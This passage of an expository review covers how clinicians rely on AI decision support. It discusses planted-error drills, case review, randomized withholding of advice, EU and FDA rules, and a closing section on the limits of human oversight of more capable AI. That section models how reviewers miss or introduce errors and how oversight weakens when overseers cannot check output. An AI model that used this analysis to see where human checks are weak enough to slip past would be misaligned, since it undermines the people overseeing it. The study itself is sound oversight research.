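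These findings do not necessarily mean that physicians lost trust in SHAKED. The odds of their using it remained about three times as high when radiology consultations were involved. A physician who has learned that the tool helps with those decisions but adds little for a sprained ankle will open it less often and use it better. Physicians may also stop asking about a common problem after reading the same sound advice several times. But the figures are equally consistent with physicians having found the tool disappointing. To separate these explanations, the hospital would have to ask the same physicians about their trust each week and compare use for similar patients at similar points in the shift.

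The trial cannot show whether physicians relied on SHAKED appropriately, because only one output in a sample of 100 was inappropriate, leaving almost no opportunity to see whether they would catch errors. (With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent.) Low use also makes the trial's other results harder to interpret. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, but if physicians left the tool closed for most patients by the end, a benefit for the rest would have been hard to detect.

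Use can also rise over time, as it did at Penda Health during the evaluation of the first version of AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues report that in July 2024 the share of consultations in which clinicians used the tool ranged from 29 to 54 percent across the 16 clinics. By September, seven clinics exceeded 60 percent and one had reached 81 percent, while the clinic that started lowest was at 45 percent. All the clinics had the same software, so differences this large probably reflect staff, patients and local management more than the quality of the advice. Partly for this reason, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* combined the usage logs with interviews of 42 staff members, including 10 clinic managers.

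### Acceptance and use over months and years

Four weeks or three months is short compared with the life of a hospital system. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, sorted 67 papers by how long each system had been running when researchers collected the data. The times ranged from the first days to 18 years, but 28 of the papers covered the first six months. The reviewers excluded another 196 papers because they did not report the timing. A usage rate is difficult to interpret without knowing how long the system had been running. In the SHAKED figures, for example, the first and last weeks would have given opposite impressions of the same tool.

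The reasons clinicians gave for using or avoiding a system changed with how long it had been in use. In the first six months, they complained about opaque systems, missing instructions and lost time. They rarely raised doubts about the accuracy of the data behind the recommendations before the seventh month, by which time they also understood the systems better. They reported poor fit with their daily routine in every period. After five years, they described ways of working around a system's limits. These workarounds can keep usage figures high, because a clinician may still open the tool at every visit while skipping the part that causes trouble.

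Reports of benefits and harms mostly stopped after the first year. Newton and colleagues suggest that clinicians may become so used to a system that they stop noticing what it does, though researchers may also have stopped asking. If clinicians do stop noticing, a survey in the fifth year could find little enthusiasm for a tool that everyone uses daily. In two of the studies, updates to related hospital software disrupted established use of decision support, in one case more than five years after its introduction.

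The review's most encouraging evidence on overreliance comes from studies of systems in their second to fifth year, which often reported that clinicians combined recommendations with their own judgment and rejected those that did not fit. Newton and colleagues see this as support for the theory that familiarity helps people recognize a system's limits. The evidence is thin, because only six of the papers covered those years, and across the whole review 52 percent used surveys and only 19 percent analyzed system data. The studies also examined different systems at different ages, and those that lasted five years were ones that hospitals chose to keep. Clinicians who say they now reject poor recommendations may well do so, but confirming it would require following the same people and comparing how much wrong advice they accept in the first and third years.

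## Testing measures with planted errors, case review and randomized display

Hospitals can try to predict which doctors will catch a system's next mistake from trust scores, override rates and reading times. To show that any of these measures is useful, researchers have to compare it with how often the same doctors later accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Few have done so outside the laboratory, and Raees and Papangelis list measurement in applied settings among the field's gaps. The main obstacle is that in ordinary care nobody knows whether the advice is wrong at the time it appears.

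### What counts as a prediction

A measure predicts appropriate reliance if clinicians' scores on it are related to how well they use advice on later cases. To test this, researchers must score the later decisions without using the original measure.

RAIR, the share of a person's mistakes that they correct by switching to right advice, therefore cannot count as a prediction of how well that person used advice on the same cases. It is a description of those cases. The circularity is easier to miss when researchers relate RAIR to final accuracy. For the invented clinicians A and B, who gave the same first answers to 100 cases, the number of right final answers was:

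Right answers = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

RAIR would correlate with accuracy on the cases used to calculate it, largely because of how it is calculated. To test whether RAIR predicts later behavior, researchers could calculate it from January's cases and compare it with the errors the same clinicians accept in June.

Breast screening has come closer to this kind of test than most fields, though it tests the reading of mammograms rather than the use of advice. British screening readers take a yearly test, called PERFORMS, of mammograms with known answers. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real work. Readers who found many cancers in practice had significantly higher test scores than readers who found few cancers and recalled many healthy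 women. But the reported F statistic implies that differences between the four groups of readers accounted for only about 4 percent of the variance in test scores, so the test would be a poor way to pick out individual readers.

The choice of outcome matters too. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those who caught more cancers in a test set later improved more in real cancer detection (a correlation of 0.69). Readers who wrongly flagged more normal mammograms also improved more (a correlation of −0.53 with specificity). A cancer detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so some of these readers may have improved only by recalling more women.

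Even a sound correlation across clinicians may not hold within one clinician. The table shows three hypothetical clinicians who each receive wrong advice on easy and hard cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor G | 5 seconds, 60% of errors caught | 10 seconds, 40% caught | 7.5 seconds, 50% caught |
| Doctor H | 10 seconds, 75% caught | 15 seconds, 55% caught | 12.5 seconds, 65% caught |
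| Doctor J | 15 seconds, 90% caught | 20 seconds, 70% caught | 17.5 seconds, 80% caught |

Of the three doctors, the slower ones catch more errors. But each doctor catches fewer errors on slower decisions, because the hard cases take longer. A hospital could reasonably use average time to decide which of these doctors needs training. If it used time to choose which of Doctor H's decisions to review, however, it would check the quick ones and miss most of the errors.

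### Planting errors in live work

The most direct way to measure overreliance is to make some advice wrong on purpose and see who accepts it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organizations do this routinely, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. In its medical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and the hospital has the AI insert a small but important medical mistake in about one email in a thousand. A doctor who tries to send that email fails the drill.

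Such errors are easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a false but convincing answer to an examination question about an abnormal heart sound. Its answer was a narrowed valve, but the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Choosing the right errors is harder, because everyone passes if the errors are too obvious, and the drill doesn't measure reliance if no doctor could have spotted them. Hunter and colleagues count people as overreliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the hospital also needs some idea of how well its doctors do unaided.

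Planted errors raise an ethical problem because one could reach a patient. In the email example, the software blocks sending during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply is urgent. A planted wrong dose on a busy ward would be much harder to contain. Hunter and colleagues recommend a separate training environment for settings where the risk is too high. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, switch to unmonitored AI tools or start rejecting good advice. To address this, they recommend debriefing staff after each drill, which takes time.

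Another weakness of a drill that contains only errors is that a doctor who rejects all advice will pass. Hospitals also need to score responses to comparable correct advice.

Planting whole fictitious patients avoids much of the danger, because no real patient's care depends on the answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part but did not know which cases were planted. The mammograms carried fictitious names and histories, and the software identified a case as planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The study took up radiologists' reading time, and creating convincing records took a good deal of work.

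The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic, though that difference could be chance. The settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but this pattern would be expected if people need stronger evidence to report something they rarely see. Clinicians may likewise be more likely to miss errors in advice when those errors are rare. In the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, 11 of 21 recommendations were wrong, so clinicians had far more reason to be on guard than they would with a system that is wrong once a week.

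Evans and colleagues planted difficult cases rather than wrong advice, but a hospital could do both by attaching a wrong recommendation to a fictitious patient. This should work in specialties that read images in batches, but not on a ward, where doctors would notice that the patient didn't exist.

### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted tests for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the planted image. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require the technique and use it to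 identify officers who detect too few threats.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well officers detect real prohibited items. They used data on 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and on 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. This corresponds to an increase from 79 percent of items found, the study average, to about 85 percent.

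This is better evidence of validity than exists for most clinical measures, because the covert tests were a separate outcome for the same people. But the scores included images from up to six months after each covert test as well as before, so they did not strictly predict the results. The scores also counted only hits, so an officer who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms to rule this out.

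The tests can also become less useful over time. Officers' average detection rate rose during the four years, perhaps because they improved or because they had seen the same images before. As more officers neared a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart by their scores. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90 percent. They also warn that officers who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no image was planted. A doctor who questions a recommendation and learns that it was not a planted error might likewise assume it is right.

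Covert tests work only if staff don't know they are being tested. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that when an outside contractor repeated tests that local staff had been running at 40 American airports, officers did worse in the contractor's tests at most of the airports. The agency in charge suspected that officers had been recognizing the local testers, some of whom were colleagues or other government employees. A hospital could easily have the same problem if its own quality team planted the errors, since news of a drill would spread through a ward within hours.

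### Thirty-eight doctors and 76 unsafe recommendations

In a simulated ward, researchers can plant dangerous advice without endangering anyone. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the sepsis simulation that also produced the eye-tracking data. Thirty-eight physicians took part, completing 228 trials in total, though the eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of them. After seeing each recommendation, the physicians stated their final doses and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to administer its recommended doses automatically.

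The physicians would have stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones, or about 107 of 228 overall (47 percent). A hospital that knew only the overall rate could not distinguish these physicians from a group that stopped every second recommendation without reading it. Like an override rate, the overall rate also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If only 5 percent of recommendations had been unsafe and the physicians had responded in the same way, the rate would have fallen to 32 percent, and nearly nine in ten of the stopped recommendations would have been safe.

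The abstract's more favorable comparison, 92 percent of unsafe recommendations rejected against 29 percent of safe ones, uses two definitions of rejection. The 92 percent includes physicians who did not stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, while the 29 percent excludes such requests. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 36 percent of the safe trials, so the comparable figure for safe advice must be between 36 and 65 percent. Asking for help is still a sensible response to a strange recommendation, and physicians did it more often after unsafe advice (57 percent of trials) than after safe advice.

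The stop decision is also closer to a stated intention than to an act, since no machine was going to give the drugs. The doses physicians chose are a better behavioral measure, and they are less reassuring. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. Some physicians may therefore have refused to let the AI treat the patient while still moving their own prescription toward its dose. The physicians who were most influenced tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose on a real ward.

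Festor and colleagues also tried to predict which physicians would miss the unsafe advice. Physicians whose initial doses were far from their colleagues' average were not significantly more likely to accept it, and previous experience with AI made no detectable difference. These were weak tests, because each physician saw only two unsafe recommendations. Even if all 38 physicians had the same 83 percent chance of stopping each one, on average about 26 would stop both, 11 would stop one and one would stop neither. A manager who saw those results might send the physician who stopped neither for retraining, even though that physician was no worse than the others.

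The 83 percent is probably higher than a hospital should expect from a real system, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had no time pressure. The researcher who played the nurse tried to persuade each physician to accept one of the two unsafe recommendations. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted advice they had intended to stop.

### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect record over a small number of tests is weaker evidence than it looks. If a doctor accepts wrong advice with probability p, the chance of catching all of n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest acceptance rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

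Highest plausible acceptance rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A doctor who catches 30 errors out of 30 might still accept nearly one in ten.

Comparing two groups takes more. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether doctors with high trust scores accept 20 percent of wrong advice and doctors with low scores accept 10 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual significance threshold, the number of planted errors needed in each group is:

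n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

About 200 responses per group are enough only if every response is independent. If each doctor responds to ten errors, and responses by the same doctor correlate at just 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to roughly 370 per group. The simulation had 76 unsafe trials in total.

Scoring individual doctors is harder still. If a hospital gave every doctor 30 planted errors and sent those who accepted five or more for training, a doctor whose true acceptance rate is 10 percent would have an 18 percent chance of being sent, and one whose true rate is 20 percent would have a 26 percent chance of not being sent. Testing would also be slow if the hospital planted only one error in every thousand AI-drafted replies. A doctor who sends 20 of these replies a day would meet a planted error about every 50 working days and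 would need nearly seven years to see 30.

The airport data give a realistic idea of how many planted images it takes to score individuals. Buser and colleagues calculated how many each officer had to see for the scores to reach a given reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. On average, it took 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the same formula, 30 images would give a reliability of only about 0.36. Airports can reach the higher figures because an officer saw an average of 345 planted images in six months. At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, that means looking at about 12,000 bags. Few doctors see that many recommendations from one system.

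Most hospitals would do better to pool the results and use them to compare wards, displays or software versions. Individual doctors could still learn from the errors they missed, but hospitals should not rank them by their scores.

### Reviewing cases without knowing what the clinician did

Hospitals can also study the errors a system makes in normal use. Experts take a random sample of past cases, judge whether the advice was right, and compare their verdicts with what the clinicians did. Unlike planting errors, this exposes nobody to extra risk, but reviewers need access to patients' records and a way to promptly report any patient who still needs treatment.

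The reviewers should judge the advice before they learn how the clinician responded or what happened to the patient. A reviewer who knows that a patient died after a clinician dismissed an alert will find it hard to judge the alert wrong. Evans and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the share of cancers counted as missed ranged from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether reviewers of the older mammogram knew that the woman was later diagnosed. The hospital could show reviewers the advice and the record as it stood when the advice appeared, then reveal the clinician's decision after the reviewers enter a verdict. The sample must include accepted advice as well as overrides, or the review cannot measure how often clinicians accepted wrong advice.

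Two reviews of Penda Health's AI Consult show how much the results of case review depend on the reviewers and their instructions. Before Penda redesigned the tool, its quality team audited 100 random cases, comparing the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes. The team found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess, according to Korom and colleagues. In the later study by Agweyu and colleagues, outside physicians reviewed 1,469 visits with the same version of the tool and found harmful advice in 115, or 8 percent. If the true rate had been 8 percent, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases would have been less than one in a thousand. The two groups must therefore have had different samples or, more likely, different definitions of harm. The quality team reserved its lowest score for actively harmful advice, such as an unnecessary test, while many of the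 harms in the later study were omissions.

The main burden of case review is expert time. If a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, reviewers have to read about 4,000 cases to find 200 wrong recommendations. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every case, that takes more than 1,300 hours. Hospitals can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from cases where errors seem likely, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the rates.

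### Hiding or delaying advice at random

Neither planted errors nor case review alone can show what the clinician would have done without the advice, which made Penda's counts of harmful advice hard to interpret. Random withholding deals with this problem. The system prepares and stores advice for every patient but shows it only for a randomly chosen subset. Researchers call the hidden version silent deployment.

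Suppose clinicians' decisions match the AI's incorrect advice in 35 percent of cases when clinicians can see the advice and in 20 percent when it is hidden. The advice accounts for 15 percentage points of the errors, and the other 20 would have happened anyway. The same comparison for correct advice shows how many good decisions the system added. Researchers still need a case review or a later diagnosis to establish which advice was correct.

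*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops a statistical method for this kind of experiment. Researchers often see the outcome of only one of the possible decisions. If a doctor sends a patient home without a biopsy, nobody learns what the biopsy would have found. Randomizing the display helps because patients whose clinicians see the advice are then comparable, on average, to patients whose clinicians don't. The method also requires that the display affect patients only through the clinician's decision, so patients should not know whether the clinician saw the advice.

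Deciding patient by patient whether to hide advice can still give the wrong answer if clinicians change as they get used to the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects. As an invented example, doctors who have never used an AI might make the right decision for 70 percent of patients.

| Effect | Comparison | Invented result |
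|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the AI against never using it | 80% − 70% = +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 75% − 80% = −5 points |
| Global | Long use against never using it | 75% − 70% = +5 points |
| Skilling | The AI taken away after long use against never using it | 64% − 70% = −6 points |

The real benefit of adopting the system is the global effect, 5 points. If the hospital hid the advice for a random half of patients, doctors might still form the same habits from seeing it for the other half. They would then be right in 75 percent of cases with the advice and 64 percent without it. The measured benefit would be 11 points, more than twice the real one, because the doctors had become less accurate without the advice.

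The bias can also make a tool look less useful than it is. At Penda, the share of visits in which clinicians with AI Consult initially triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Those clinicians would probably also have done better on visits where the advice was hidden, so comparing their visits with and without it would have understated the tool's benefit. Penda avoided this by showing the advice to some clinicians and not to others. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

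Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs more clinicians because it randomizes clinicians rather than patients. They also reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that users adapt.

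A milder alternative is to delay the advice for a random share of patients until the clinician has entered a plan. That plan provides the first answer that RAIR and RSR require. This adds a short delay for each of these patients, which may be too long in an emergency.

Whether it is ethical to withhold a tool depends on what the hospital already knows about its benefits. If nobody has shown that the tool helps, patients without it lose no proven benefit, and a gradual rollout leaves some clinicians without it anyway. Once there is good evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives, hiding it for half of the patients is very hard to defend. Taking a tool away from clinicians who have come to depend on it is also risky, and the skilling effect measures that risk. The best time for a randomized test is therefore before the hospital switches the system on for everyone.

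### The value that reliance scores leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the field pays too much attention to whether clinicians follow advice. They call trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task a "trap" for people who evaluate clinical decision support. These measures suit a system that gives one answer to one question, which the clinician then accepts or rejects. In practice, clinicians may take part of a recommendation, use it to explain a decision to a patient, or get an idea from it that the designers never expected. In the team's earlier study of the AI Clinician, the clinicians who found the system most useful treated its advice as one more piece of evidence.

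An experiment may record that an incorrect AI diagnosis misled a doctor, but in a clinic the same diagnosis might prompt a further test or an early follow-up visit that reveals the real problem. The experiment would count the diagnosis as harmful even though it helped the patient. An AI's role can also change between the experiment and the ward, so a model's good scores when giving second opinions may be weak evidence of how well it works as a bedside alert.

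These are good reasons to measure more than reliance, but researchers still need to know whether clinicians catch errors. A tool that helps doctors explain treatment to patients can still suggest a dangerous dose, and doctors who find it useful may be less inclined to check. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance, but they ask researchers to collect them in more realistic settings and to look at the clinician's final goal. Studies with planted errors can do both. In the intensive care simulation, a physician could change just one of the two drugs or call a senior colleague, and the researchers recorded both actions. A longer simulation could follow the patient through the next few hours and count an error as caught if the wrong dose never reached the drip, however the team stopped it.

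## What the clinical evidence implies for human oversight of more capable AI

Companies and regulators often treat a person's power to reject an AI system's output as a safeguard. A doctor can dismiss a wrong recommendation, and a programmer can stop an AI agent from deleting a folder. Studies of decision support are useful beyond hospitals because they test whether people use that power when the output is wrong.

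### Four premises behind human oversight

The argument that AI output is safe because a person can reject it depends on four premises, each of which needs its own test. The person must look at the output, be able to tell wrong output from right, and act on that judgment. Any failure in these steps must also be visible in the records, or nobody will know that the safeguard has stopped working.

| Premise | Measure that tests it | Main weakness of the measure |
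|---|---|---|
| The person looks | Response time, gaze, how often the person opens the details | A quick glance can be enough, and a long look may end in confusion |
| The person can tell wrong from right | Discrimination (d′), from responses to planted errors and to comparable right output | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| The person acts on the judgment | The person's private verdict compared with the final decision | Asking for a verdict may change the decision |
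| The records would show a failure | Blind review of a random sample that includes accepted output | The reviewers may not know the right answer either |

Human review can be a poor safeguard even when the failure rate at each step is moderate. Suppose a reviewer looks at 90 percent of wrong outputs, recognizes 75 percent of those as wrong, and rejects 90 percent of the ones recognized. The reviewer then stops 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 61 percent, of the errors. Making the reviewer look at every output would raise that only to about 68 percent.

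Human oversight depends on reviewers examining the AI's output, recognizing its errors and acting on that judgment. Clinicians have fallen short on all three. At Duke, they closed most inpatient alerts in under three seconds. In a German study, dermatologists looked at every AI rating but showed no sign of telling right ratings from wrong ones. In an intensive care simulation, two junior physicians recognized unsafe advice but followed it after a nurse persuaded them to. Override logs usually don't record whether the alert was right.

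Trust questionnaires test none of the four premises, though they can help explain a failure.

### What European and American rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

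These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus was in force by the end of July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules, but those rules now start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The European Parliament's summary gives the same new date for AI built into regulated products, and December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

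In the United States, a 2016 law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance revised in January 2026. Under the fourth criterion, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected patient data.

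Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review. A sepsis alarm that calls for immediate treatment would therefore probably remain a regulated device. The guidance's examples of software that can be exempt include drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings, but clinicians override these warnings in very large numbers, and reviewers have judged many of the overrides inappropriate.

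Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's fourth criterion requires evidence that clinicians catch errors. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and such a test could include planted errors, but the guidance does not ask for them. Both mostly concern what the person is able to do, so a company could provide a clear explanation and a working stop button without finding out how often doctors notice a wrong dose.

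The guidance discusses automation bias, including the danger that clinicians fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the revision moved this discussion to the fourth criterion but still bases it on one paper from 2004. More recent trials would give the FDA a much better basis for deciding when clinicians who can review advice actually do so.

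Article 14's awareness requirement has some experimental support. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. A regulator would also need to know whether warned people reject more correct advice, since a warning could make them suspicious of all the AI's advice.

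The American rules may soon change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Katten describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely modeled on physician training, that would combine laboratory benchmarks with confirmation in clinical use. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. A competency test for the device would not show whether its users can catch its mistakes, but the clinical stage would be a convenient time to test that too.

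### Physicians who received wrong AI output

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would discover an AI's mistake from the results of their own treatment. Their two experiments included 105 and 118 physicians from an online panel, after exclusions. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

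In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whether or not they were labeled highly sensitive. But physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with that label and 56 percent of the others. Afterward, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average rating was 69.5 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

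The patients labeled less sensitive received about ten fewer doses per physician than the other 30 patients, which meant about five fewer recoveries.

A hospital that checked the AI's labels against recovery rates would even have concluded that the AI worked. At these treatment rates, about 65 percent of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, but only because more of the highly sensitive group received the drug. To find the mistake, the hospital would have to compare the recovery rates of treated patients under each label.

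In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. The higher rating is close to 70, so some physicians may have reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered instead of how much the drug helped, but that would not explain the lower rating for the second group.

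Physicians' stated views of the AI did not predict how much its labels influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average after seeing all 60 patients. The F statistic for the relation between these ratings and the labels' effect on treatment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02 in size, with an approximate 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 0.2. General attitudes to AI had no significant effect either, but the result for positive attitudes was close to the threshold (p = 0.073) and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, similar to the weak links in other studies of clinicians.

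The task was much simpler than medicine. Physicians had no patient histories to consult, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that many participants may have assumed the AI was already validated. Each physician also saw less clear evidence than the averages suggest. With about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance, so a careful physician could have ruled out a very large difference between the groups but not a moderate one.

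*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted the tool.

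Patel, who writes a newsletter on health technology, reports that the mistakes appeared in three of the six cases. Physicians in the group with errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group. Their first choice of diagnosis was also correct 18.3 percentage points less often. The newsletter gives the drop in the diagnostic reasoning score as 14 points, but the two averages differ by 11.6, so the larger figure probably comes from a statistical adjustment.

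The drop in scores was probably larger than average on the three cases that contained mistakes. If the mistakes lowered scores only on those cases, the drop there was about 23 points. If they also affected only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, the drop for those physicians was about 33 points.

Patel calls the difference a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had access to the AI. The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap may exist because the error-free suggestions helped the control group. A third group without AI would have shown how well these physicians did alone. The trial does show that training, voluntary use and full freedom to reject the advice did not protect physicians from the AI's mistakes. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

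### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

Even a reviewer who catches most errors can lower a system's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer flags 60 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones, and replaces every flagged output with an answer that is right 80 percent of the time. If q is the share of outputs that are wrong, the number of right answers gained per 1,000 outputs is:

Net gain = 1,000 × [q × 0.60 × 0.80 − (1 − q) × 0.05 × 0.20]

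| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.0 | 9.5 | +14.5 |
| 2% | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 9.9 | −5.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10.0 | −9.5 |

The reviewer raises accuracy from 95 to about 96.5 percent when 5 percent of the outputs are wrong, but lowers it from 99 to about 98.5 percent when 1 percent are wrong. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2 percent. Below that rate, an equally skilled reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, because there are fewer errors to catch and about as many right answers to change by mistake.

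This reviewer is also good by clinical standards. Flagging 60 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones gives a d′ of 1.9, well above the roughly 1 for nurses and physicians in the vignette study. An article in Medical Economics argues that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, adding a physician tends to make results worse, and cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The example shows how this can happen even when the physician is skilled at spotting errors.

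A reviewer with the same d′ could avoid this loss by flagging only 1 percent of right outputs. That reviewer would catch about 33 percent of wrong outputs and, at a 1 percent error rate, would gain 0.7 right answers per 1,000 instead of losing 5.1. Sending the original reviewer's flagged outputs to a panel that was right 95 percent of the time would help more, with a gain of 3.2 per 1,000. An organization therefore needs to know how accurate the AI is compared with whoever supplies the replacements.

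The figure of 80 percent may also be too high for the cases the AI gets wrong, since cases that an excellent AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too. If replacements were right only half the time on those cases but 90 percent of the time on the others, the reviewer would still lose about 2 right answers per 1,000 at a 1 percent error rate.

These calculations count every mistake equally, but real mistakes differ greatly in harm. At a 1 percent error rate, the reviewer corrects 4.8 errors and introduces 9.9, so review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are, on average, more than 2.1 times as harmful as the new ones. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, they would have to be about 21 times as harmful. A lethal dose could easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary blood test, so a hospital might sensibly keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy.

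Whether human review is worthwhile also depends on which errors the reviewer catches. The unsafe doses in the intensive care simulation were extreme, but most of the major harms at Penda Health were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to notice. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of all errors but few of the worst ones may not prevent enough harm to outweigh the mistakes that review introduces.

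### When the overseer cannot check the answer

As AI improves, its overseers may meet output that they have no way to judge. Someone in that position flags right and wrong output at the same rate, and the formula then becomes much simpler:

Net gain = number of flags × (accuracy of replacements − accuracy of the AI)

An overseer who cannot tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones can make the results worse by flagging answers for replacement. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the replacements are right 80 percent of the time, flagging 50 answers leaves 7.5 fewer right answers on average, and flagging more increases the loss. The overseer helps only by supplying more accurate answers than the AI, which is unlikely for someone who cannot recognize a good answer.

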